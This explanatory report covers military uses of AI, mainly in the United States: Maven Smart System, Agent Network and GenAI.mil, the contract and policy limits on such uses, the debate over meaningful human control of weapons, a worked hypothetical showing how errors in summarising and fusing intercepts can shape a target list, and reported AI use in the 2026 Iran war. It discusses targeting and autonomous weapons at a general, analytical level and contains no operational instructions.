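# Human Control of Military AI and the Limits Set by Contract and Policy

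## Military uses of AI and who sets limits on them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise documents, forecast the need for spare parts, rank targets and coordinate armed drones. Some of this software does only one task, but much of the newer software runs on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind commercial chatbots, which users can apply to many tasks. Military leaders, suppliers, legislatures and groups of states all try to limit these uses, each with a different instrument. Much of the public record on how such limits work comes from the United States, whose Department of Defense (the Department) has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

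In early 2026, the Department sought the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department responded with two formal designations of the company as a supply chain risk, which let it exclude Anthropic's products from its systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal district court in California found one designation unlawful and retaliatory in August, but a divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September under a different statute, reasoning that Anthropic could influence how the model behaves. Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's ruling.

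A model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters that a computer has adjusted using large amounts of data. It takes an input, such as a paragraph or an image, and computes an output. An agent is software that uses a model to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) gives the examples of running a scheduled search or an email campaign. The kill chain is the military term for the steps of an attack: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a weapon, striking, and assessing the result. Procurement is the process by which a government specifies, buys, tests and accepts what it needs. Many limits on military products arise during procurement because the buyer has to write down what the product is for.

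### The range of uses

Military uses of AI differ in how many steps separate the software's output from an act of force. Office work is the furthest removed. A clerk, lawyer or contracting officer uploads documents or types a question, the model returns a summary, draft or answer, and the same person corrects it and sends it on. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, says the War Department's version of ChatGPT supports document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) describes another tool that searches more than 50,000 defence policy documents.

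Translation systems turn foreign speech or text into text that an analyst can read. An error matters more in an intercept, where it may end up in a report on what somebody intends to do, than in a supplier's brochure, where it wastes time. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that planned regional computing centres would help adapt models to local dialects in intercepted communications from the Middle East, one of several uses he listed for the centres (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

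Logistics software uses stock levels, transport schedules and engine sensor readings to forecast shortages and breakdowns. Supply officers and maintenance crews act on these forecasts. The US Air Force has pursued this kind of predictive maintenance (Courtney, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, 2026), and US Indo-Pacific Command is working on a decision tool for sustainment and risk.

Intelligence analysts receive more drone video, satellite images, intercepts and reports than they can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. The Department founded Project Maven in 2017 to address this problem. According to Stanley, analysts at that time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone feeds. Maven's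 models processed the video first and labeled objects of interest, and an analyst then checked the labels.

Planning tools use the positions of forces, the terrain and an objective to generate courses of action for staff to compare. Simulations run a plan against a modelled enemy and estimate the likely result. Staff use that result to revise the plan, and the commander uses it to choose a course of action.

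Cyber operations don't fit the ordering well. Given program code or a description of a network, an AI system can identify a weakness, write a repair, or write working attack code. A human operator may use the output, or an agent may run the commands itself. The same skill is used to find vulnerabilities for repair and for attack, and an intrusion may end in espionage or physical damage. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* lists cyber operations among the reported uses of Claude in the Department and the national security agencies, along with intelligence analysis and operational planning.

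Target nomination means proposing particular people, vehicles or buildings for attack. The Department's main software for it is Maven Smart System, which Palantir built out of Project Maven. It is a decision-support system, meaning that it informs or recommends decisions that a person formally makes. As CSIS describes the process, the system gathers many streams of data (179 sources in the version that US Central Command used in 2024), and computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box on the screen. The user selects one, and the software ranks the available means of striking it by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the effect through the same interface. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, by the institute's count, and Stanley puts the total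 after some weeks at more than 13,000. These figures measure output, not how long anyone looked at each target.

After a person has chosen a target and decided to fire, guidance software keeps the weapon on that target. A missile's seeker takes in radar returns or infrared images and issues steering commands, which the control surfaces carry out without human involvement.

Of the military uses of AI, drone swarms that select and engage targets are the closest to the use of force. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another and that a person commands as a group. The AI takes in the sensor feeds of all the drones, the messages among them and the commander's instruction, and produces flight paths and a division of tasks. If the drones can also choose and attack targets, the swarm is an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage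 targets without further action by an operator. Coordination and autonomy in targeting are separate properties, since a coordinated swarm may still wait for a person to approve each attack and a single drone may pick its own target.

The ordering is a rough guide to risk, and some writers think it misleading. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that AI systems filter the information that reaches commanders and shape which options look feasible, so human judgement starts from what software has already sorted. If they are right, a summary written early in the kill chain could affect a strike as much as the missile's guidance does. They reason from how command works and offer no measurements. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, also criticises the attention given to targeting, and warns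 that tools that become normal across office and operational systems may erode human consideration for the sake of speed. Distance from force still matters, though, because the number of people in a position to catch an error tends to fall as the output nears the weapon.

### Seven projects under one strategy

A single US programme covers nearly all of this range. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. Each project was to have one accountable leader and give its first demonstration within six months.

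| Project | Area | Task in the strategy | Where it falls in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Find, test and scale new ways of fighting with and against AI | Swarms |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop agents for battle management and decision support | Planning, target nomination and the steps up to a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up AI-enabled simulation | Planning and simulation |
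| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Intelligence analysis and weapons development |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" | Probably analysis and planning; the wording is abstract |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Give three million civilian and military staff direct access to leading AI models | Office work, at least to begin with |
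| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Work out how to build and deploy agents for internal workflows | Office work and administration |

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and the Department later added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Emil Michael, the Department's chief technology officer, counted only 80,000 AI users in that first month, according to DefenseScoop (2026). By late June 2026, over 1.6 million people had used the platform, according to the CDAO, but that figure includes everyone who has ever tried it and is a poor measure of daily use. Most of this use is presumably paperwork. But Stanley also mentions agents on GenAI.mil that give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict", and an officer who consults one before an attack is using an office platform for a decision about force.

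Agent Network spans more of the kill chain than any of the other six. Its remit in the strategy runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Department of War described a narrower role when it launched the network in June 2026. According to its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, and the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists military decision-making and predictive targeting as the first uses. The announcement's assurance describes the product at launch. The remit in the strategy leaves room for a later version to do more, and a press release alone does not prevent that.

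The CDAO runs Swarm Forge as a competition, and picked 25 companies from 133 submissions for a test event with military operators, planned for late June 2026 in Florida (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). Stanley calls the programme semi-autonomous, and the CDAO says the events keep human oversight of operations. One of the 25 companies is Palantir, which also supplies Maven Smart System and the groundwork for Agent Network, so one supplier may contribute to a planning screen, a target list and a swarm.

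### Why an intended use is hard to fix

An armed force buys a missile seeker for one purpose, and soldiers cannot use it for unrelated tasks. The specification sets out what the seeker must follow and in what conditions, testers measure it against the specification, and lawyers can review the weapon for that use. A general-purpose model responds to almost any text or image, so users decide what to do with it after the purchase, through the prompts they write. The same model, unchanged, can summarise a supply report in the morning and rank targets in the afternoon if somebody gives it a list of detected vehicles and asks for the most important first.

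The contracts are similarly broad, with a stated purpose that seems to cover almost any military activity. In July 2025 the Department made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for applications from warfighting to logistics.

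The same difficulty affects testing. Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, explains that the Department's testers work towards an "assurance case", a structured argument from evidence that a system is trustworthy enough to field in a specific range of operational contexts. His examples are narrow systems, such as a classifier for submarine sonar signals and a tracker for objects in the air, and testers can specify the context for each. For a general-purpose model, somebody must first choose the contexts, and users may later choose others. The product also keeps changing. Hegseth's strategy calls for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, while Courtney finds that authorisation to run software on the services' networks routinely takes three to six months or longer.

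Users add further uses when they build their own agents. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that one official had counted 100,000 agents about two weeks after the Department began to release them on GenAI.mil. In May, Stanley gave a lower figure of over 60,000 agents "deployed", which may be a stricter count. By either count, staff created far more uses than any procurement officer could have written into a contract beforehand.

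The label "targeting" covers different functions within a single system. In Maven Smart System, CSIS explains, computer-vision models trained for specific tasks detect objects. A language model lets analysts ask questions in ordinary words, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and helps develop courses of action. That model was still Claude during the 2026 war with Iran, according to press reports cited by CSIS. A supplier could reasonably describe the language model's work as analysis, and a critic could reasonably describe it as targeting.

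A buyer can narrow the use of a general-purpose model by controlling the network it runs on, the data it can reach, and the tools an agent may operate. GenAI.mil was at first cleared only for controlled unclassified information, which kept classified target data off it. Such controls limit who can use a model and with what data more than they limit what people ask it. The strategy includes plans to extend GenAI.mil to all classification levels.

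### Four places a limit can sit

If a product's design does not determine how it is used, a rule has to set the limits. That rule can be part of military policy, a contract, a statute or a treaty, and the practical difference between these is who can change the rule.

Military policy consists of the directives, strategies and memoranda that a defence ministry writes for itself. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense can issue, amend or withdraw them without asking Congress or a supplier. The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a strategy for responsible AI in 2022. In January 2026, Secretary Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his new strategy. He also ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with authority to waive non-statutory requirements. The board, whose task is to speed things up, can therefore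 waive a testing rule that exists only in policy, but not one set by an Act of Congress.

A contract binds both parties, and ordinarily both must agree to change what it permits. The supplier may have a usage policy that lists permitted and prohibited uses, and the policy binds a customer who accepts it by contract. The government also has bargaining power because it can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth has ordered "any lawful use" language into the Department's AI contracts. Outsiders often cannot tell what was agreed. In May 2026 the Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, objects in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the Department disclosed virtually nothing about the agreements' terms. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain the 2025 contracts, and many of the pages were heavily redacted.

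Only Congress can change a statute, and it needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department to write a policy on the security and governance of AI systems and to set up a team that develops standards for model performance, testing and ethical use. According to Courtney's summary, these sections mostly require the Department to make rules and let it decide much of their content. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin announced a bill that would go further if enacted. It would require a person to decide when and how autonomous weapons launch, bar the Department from using AI for mass surveillance, and reserve nuclear decisions to the President, according to Good Morning America (2026).

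The limits on what the Secretary can do without a statute are open to pressure. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters by October 2027. A new unified combatant command requires authorisation by statute, but the project's leaders wrote in November 2026 that if Congress does not legislate, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

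A treaty binds only the states that join it, and changing one takes the agreement of other governments. The main forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries at the convention's November 2026 review conference supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties settled on a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Even a binding text would cover only weapons that select and engage targets, and would most likely exclude an intelligence summary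 or a ranked list of targets that a person then approves. Limits on those uses would have to come from policy, contract, statute and the existing law of war.

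## What human control over the use of force requires

Many proposals to limit autonomous weapons would require "meaningful human control", meaning that people keep enough understanding, time and power to be responsible for a use of force. Governments and campaigners have argued since 2013 about what a person has to know and do to have that control, and at what stage.

### From a campaign demand to two conditions

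The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) examined UK policy on autonomous weapons and called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. This duty is wider than the ban on fully autonomous armed robots that the group already supported, because it applies to attacks with any weapon.

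Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), written for a Geneva meeting that November, asked diplomats what kind of control people should have over an autonomous weapon, and at what point that control stops being meaningful. The group's own answers were brief. Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control had to amount to more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction. Elsewhere, the group asked that people make legal decisions and deliberate morally about each attack. It would be hard to build a weapon to that description or test one against it.

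Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They borrowed from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an act if they have "guidance control" over it. The process that leads to the act must respond to reasons, so an agoraphobic who sees good reason to help a stranger in the street but cannot go outside lacks this control. The process must also be the person's own, so someone who has been brainwashed lacks it too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both tests to the people and the machine together. On this view, handing a task to a machine does not in itself end anyone's responsibility.

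They call their version of the reasons test "tracking", a term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer mistakes a replay of last year's tennis final for this year's, and the same player wins both. The viewer is right about this year's winner only by luck, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if that player had lost this year. A system that a commander uses to check for children at a target tracks their presence if it would report children whenever they were there and would not report them when they weren't. The system must also track the commander's reasons, so if the presence of children is a reason to call off the attack, its behaviour has to change accordingly. Probabilistic systems can pass this test, but somebody must decide how reliable they need to be for the purpose.

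"Tracing" is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version of ownership. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible, having chosen to drink knowing that a drive would follow. Similarly, tracing a weapon's effects back through operators, commanders and designers must lead to at least one person who both can understand the system's capabilities and possible effects and understands that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without any bad intention. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate the machine. Nobody meets the condition, which leaves a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

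The theory does not settle whose reasons a system should track, so people who agree that a weapon must track reasons may still disagree about whether a particular weapon does. Meaningful control also does not make an attack lawful. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is clearly guilty because of that control.

### Where people can exercise control

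People can shape what a weapon does at six points, and each has its own weakness.

| Point | What people can settle there | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers choose the sensors, the means of stopping the weapon, and the target profile (the shape, heat or radar signature that triggers a strike) | They do not know the place or day of the attack |
| Testing | Testers measure how the weapon performs, including against jamming and deception | Their results hold only for conditions like those of the test |
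| Setting the bounds | A commander limits the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes | The facts may change after activation |
| Approving each engagement | An operator accepts or rejects a particular strike | The operator may lack the time or information to disagree |
| Supervision | An operator watches the weapon and can abort | The strike may be over before the operator can react |
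| Review afterwards | Investigators establish what happened and who was responsible, and engineers correct faults | The harm is already done |

Testing is harder than it looks, because a system can give the right answers for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a program that seemed to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. It was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Testing it on more pictures of the same kind would not have exposed the fault, so testers of a weapon have to vary the background as well as the target.

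Control over a system in use can also depend on work done beforehand. Modern airliners have collision-avoidance systems whose instructions pilots normally follow in an emergency but can override. A pilot who never checked the system before takeoff may be responsible for a crash that he could no longer prevent once in the air. But he can check only what the designers let him check, so they may share the responsibility.

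Writers disagree about whether early control can make up for a lack of control later. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists three widely accepted forms of control: over the weapon's parameters, over the environment of use, and through interaction between people and the machine during use. The US government prefers to consider the weapon's whole life. Its working paper for the Geneva talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), argued that laboratory work may solve a problem that appears in the field, and that new rules of engagement may solve one that appears in development. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier input cannot replace control in use, and that some systems may have to run at human speed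 to allow it. This stricter view is persuasive where a situation can change quickly, because a designer cannot know, for example, that a family has just moved into a building.

### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand describes human control by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle from detecting a target to striking it. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike until that person approves the engagement, as when an operator fires a guided missile at a chosen tank. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon can strike without approval but the person supervises it and can stop it, as with an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles. People are "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene after the weapon is activated, as with a landmine.

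The terms "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe when a person can act, but not how much that person decides. An operator who has a few seconds to approve each strike in a long series is in the loop, but sees only what the software displays and has no practical means of checking it. A commander might instead activate a weapon that can strike only one model of enemy air-defence radar, for thirty minutes, in a stretch of sea without civilian traffic. Once the weapon is active, the commander is out of the loop and doesn't know which radar it will hit, but has already decided nearly everything that matters about the attack.

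The US government and its critics agree that a human operator's involvement is not enough by itself. The United States has said that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that even an operator whose actions affect the outcome may not be in control if they cannot respond properly under the circumstances or have no idea of the system's real capabilities.

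Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss two opposing views on when a person must exercise control. The legal scholar O'Connell and the philosopher Asaro hold that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda thinks that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's existing targeting procedures before launching an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance and ahead of time, but they doubt that current procedures suffice. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to weigh before using such a weapon: its range and accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the risk of enemy tampering, the means of switching it off, and the training of its operators. Requiring a general to assess all this doesn't ensure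 that the general is able to do so.

Control in advance also weakens with time. The United States gives the example of a ceasefire agreed after a commander has authorised an attack but before the weapon strikes. US policy therefore requires a weapon to finish its engagement within the time its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. If our commander left the weapon operating over a province for a week, most of the grounds for the original decision would no longer hold.

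### The Red Cross's limits and the American standard

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, bases its position on this problem of advance judgement. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) starts from the principle that the law's duties fall on people, who cannot pass the legal assessment of an attack to a machine. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose exactly which object will trigger a strike, or when or where it will happen, so the user must assess every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area while it is active, before activating it. The ICRC concludes that nobody can do this unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

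The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, geographic area, scale and situation of use, and would require effective supervision with the power to intervene and deactivate them.

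These limits come from particular rules of law. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilian people and objects. A warship or a military radar is a military target by nature and will probably still be one an hour later. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry troops is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way, and fleeing civilians may be driving the same model. The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. People's status can change even faster. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may look much alike to a sensor, although the law protects only the one surrendering.

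An attacker must also compare the civilian harm an attack may cause with the military advantage it offers, and both depend on when and where the strike happens. For this reason, the ICRC would limit the area, duration and number of strikes, and keep autonomous weapons away from civilians. It argues that much of this matches present practice. Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as incoming missiles, away from civilians, and almost always under real-time supervision, though landmines are the main exception.

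The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, operations and functions within one weapon. It distinguished judgment over the use of force from control of the weapon, and said that automation can improve judgment by freeing an operator from routine tasks. It also said that a machine can serve human intentions by taking control away, and gave the example of an aircraft system that takes over when the plane is about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

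According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), US delegates have argued throughout the Geneva talks that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, that fixed standards could put US forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them, and that people remain accountable whatever weapon they use. In March 2026 the delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

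The two positions agree that a machine cannot carry legal responsibility and that bounds set in advance are a means of control. The US paper of 2018 recommends geographic boundaries and sensors that react only to a specifically military signal. The positions differ over whether such bounds should be compulsory. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, as one way of using autonomy, selecting and engaging specific targets that the operator did not know of at activation. The ICRC would allow this only within tight limits and never against people, whereas the US standard leaves the choice to whoever judges what is appropriate.

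The American argument about accountability is incomplete. The tracing condition requires that the person responsible understood the weapon well enough to prevent the harm, but a rule that commanders answer for their weapons only identifies whom to blame.

### Vagueness, speed and the law-abiding machine

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that nobody knows what it means. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* points out that people use the phrase for control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. Article 36 specified individual attacks, but others dropped those words. The problem persists in diplomatic texts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts' final text in September affirmed the need for human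 control and judgment, but Turkey said for the record, according to a United Nations transcript, that these references set no new legal standard.

Philosophical work has not removed the vagueness either. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) aims to resolve an ambiguity to help make the 2018 framework easier to apply. Still, vagueness is a weak reason to prefer the American wording, since "appropriate" is at least as open. The law of war also already uses broad terms, as in the duty to take all "feasible" precautions. The ICRC's proposal largely avoids the problem because people can write down and check a limit on area or duration, although its recommendations do not give figures.

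Human control can also slow a weapon's response. The United States points to the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defence systems, which can strike incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could manually. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible for targets that arrive within seconds. This is a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every engagement, but a much weaker one against the ICRC's limits, under which a supervised gun that fires only at missiles could remain in use. Supporters of control accept that it would slow offensive weapons in populated areas, because they think an attack should not go ahead at a speed that leaves no time for judgement.

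A bolder argument is that machines may eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. The United States (2019) said that autonomous technology could reduce the risk of civilian casualties and make it easier to investigate possible violations. In its 2018 paper, it went further and argued that if a technology protects civilians better, using it is likely to be more ethical than not using it. The ICRC replies that the hardest legal judgements, such as whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, depend on context and intention, which nobody can reduce to a numerical target profile. It adds that enemies will try to hack and deceive these systems, so their reliability in peacetime is a poor guide to their performance in war.

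The evidence does not settle this dispute. A machine can outperform a gunner at hitting missiles, but that doesn't show it can recognise surrender. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think highly autonomous future weapons could remain under meaningful human control if the technology and the institutions improve enough. Others, including the Holy See, hold that it is wrong in principle for a machine to have power over a person's life or death, however accurate the machine is.

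### Systems that only inform a decision

The ICRC's 2025 paper does not cover software that aids human decisions, and some of its limits would make little sense for such software. A summary of intelligence reports, for example, has no area of operation and may influence decisions for months. But the legal duties behind the limits still apply. Whoever plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, whether the information came from a scout or a model.

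Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions are easier to apply here, since they wrote them for decision-making systems in general and also applied them to self-driving cars. Their example of the children at the target involves a system that gives a commander information about what is there. One can apply the same test to a target list by asking whether the software would have left a man off if he had been a civilian.

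Tracing is easy to satisfy on paper, because someone always signs off on a strike. The Lieber Institute's article cites other sources' reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by the Lavender system. If the reports are accurate, a person was in the loop for every strike but had very little control. For such software, the equivalents of limits on area and duration would be a minimum time for each decision and access to the evidence behind each recommendation.

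General-purpose models make tracing harder still, because the supplier knows how the model tends to fail but may not know what an officer is using it for, and the officer may never have learned about those failures. If nobody combines what the two know, the responsibility gap between programmers and commanders can arise even when no autonomous weapon is involved.

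## AI that informs human decisions: summaries, intelligence analysis and target lists

A decision-support system leaves the formal decision to a person but determines much of what that person knows when making it. Armed forces collect far more data than anyone can read, so software and analysts drop material at every step between a sensor and a target list. The officer who approves a strike sees a short description of a place or a person, and may make the wrong decision because information was dropped several steps earlier.

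### From an intercepted call to a target list

In a hypothetical case, an army's listening post records a phone call in which a man tells his cousin he will bring the boys to the old depot on Thursday.

The post records thousands of calls that day. Filtering software scores each one by the phone numbers involved and the words spoken, and passes on those above a threshold. This call gets through because it contains the word "depot". The software filters out an earlier call in which the cousin asked whether the children still wanted to play football there, so the approver will never learn that it existed. A lower threshold would have kept that call, but analysts would then have had to read many more.

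A language model next translates the call and summarizes it in one line. In the speaker's dialect, "the boys" can mean sons or fighters, and if most of the surrounding reports concern militants, the model may well choose "fighters". The summary becomes "Subject will move fighters to depot on Thursday," which omits both the ambiguity and the tone of the conversation. A better summary would have kept both meanings, but a request for brevity makes that less likely. The approver can't tell that the phrase was ambiguous without opening the recording and knowing the language.

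Fusion means combining reports from different sources. Here the software ties the phone to a location, the location to a building, and the building to a database entry that lists it as a weapons store. Each link is uncertain, but the map shows a single symbol and may omit the date of the database entry.

Fusion can also make one report look like two. Suppose the analysts start with a 10% chance that the building is in military use, and that a report of fighters there is five times as likely if the building is in military use as if it is not. One such report raises the chance to about 36%, and two independent ones raise it to about 74%. If the second report is another agency's rewording of the same call, the correct figure is still 36%. An approver who sees "two reports" cannot tell which figure applies unless the software shows where each came from.

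The software then ranks the candidate targets, perhaps by military importance and by how soon they may move. A supposed gathering of fighters could rank above an empty radar station even though the evidence for the radar station is much stronger, and a single score hides that difference. The approver also doesn't see targets below the cut-off, so can't easily check whether striking one of them would have served the purpose at less risk to civilians.

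The officer finally sees a symbol on a map, the label "fighters, weapons store", a high rank, a proposed weapon and a note of two supporting reports. Approving the strike would be reasonable on that information. A different word in the summary would probably have changed the decision, even though nobody asked the summariser to choose a target and it did not propose an attack.

### Maven Smart System

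For US forces, Maven Smart System covers much of this sequence, from combining the data to ranking the means of attack. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that in the 2026 war Maven also generated courses of action that included the direction of attack and the munitions. CSIS quotes Stanley, the Department's AI chief, as saying that this work used to run across eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. That was slow, but each transfer may also have given someone a reason to look at the target again.

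The best-known measure of the system's effect comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. With about 20 people in its targeting cell, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one of the exercises in which the corps developed the software. These exercises start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

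The comparison is impressive as a measure of labour but is a weaker guide to judgement, because practice targets don't contain unexpected civilians and the study gives no error rate for either cell. Probasco also reports that army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 did this alone, with one person working on each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

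Maven has spread quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 in 2026 by extending a growth rate that Palantir claims. By March 2026 every US combatant command used the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Department to make Maven a "program of record", an approved acquisition programme with a place in the budget. The deadline was the end of the fiscal year in September (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). In his memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, Feinberg promised stable funding and integration across the forces. The Department has since asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in fiscal year 2027.

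Maven later gained language models through a Palantir product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, drawing on Palantir's unpublished documentation, describes several tools built on this platform. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents that they upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets staff build new functions without writing code. The mistake over "the boys" could arise in any of these tools, because they all turn source material into new text. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision.

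Anthropic's Claude had performed these functions because it was the first leading model available on classified networks. Other companies have since agreed to provide models on those networks, but CSIS could not determine which of these models, if any, will replace Claude in Maven.

### AI in the 2026 Iran war

Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the US military has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data during the attack on Iran. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reproduces an official US statement, which added that people will always decide what to shoot and when. Neither statement describes what the tools contributed to any particular strike.

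Press reports go further, but differ somewhat on what Claude itself did. The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. The Guardian added that the Palantir system recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) attributes the ranking to Claude itself and says Claude also drafted legal justifications. If that is right, a military lawyer would have started with a finished argument for the strike, which makes independent judgment harder than starting from scratch.

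The most closely studied case is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the war. Reported death tolls range from more than 150, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, to at least 175, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. Most of what outsiders know about the Department's internal investigation comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

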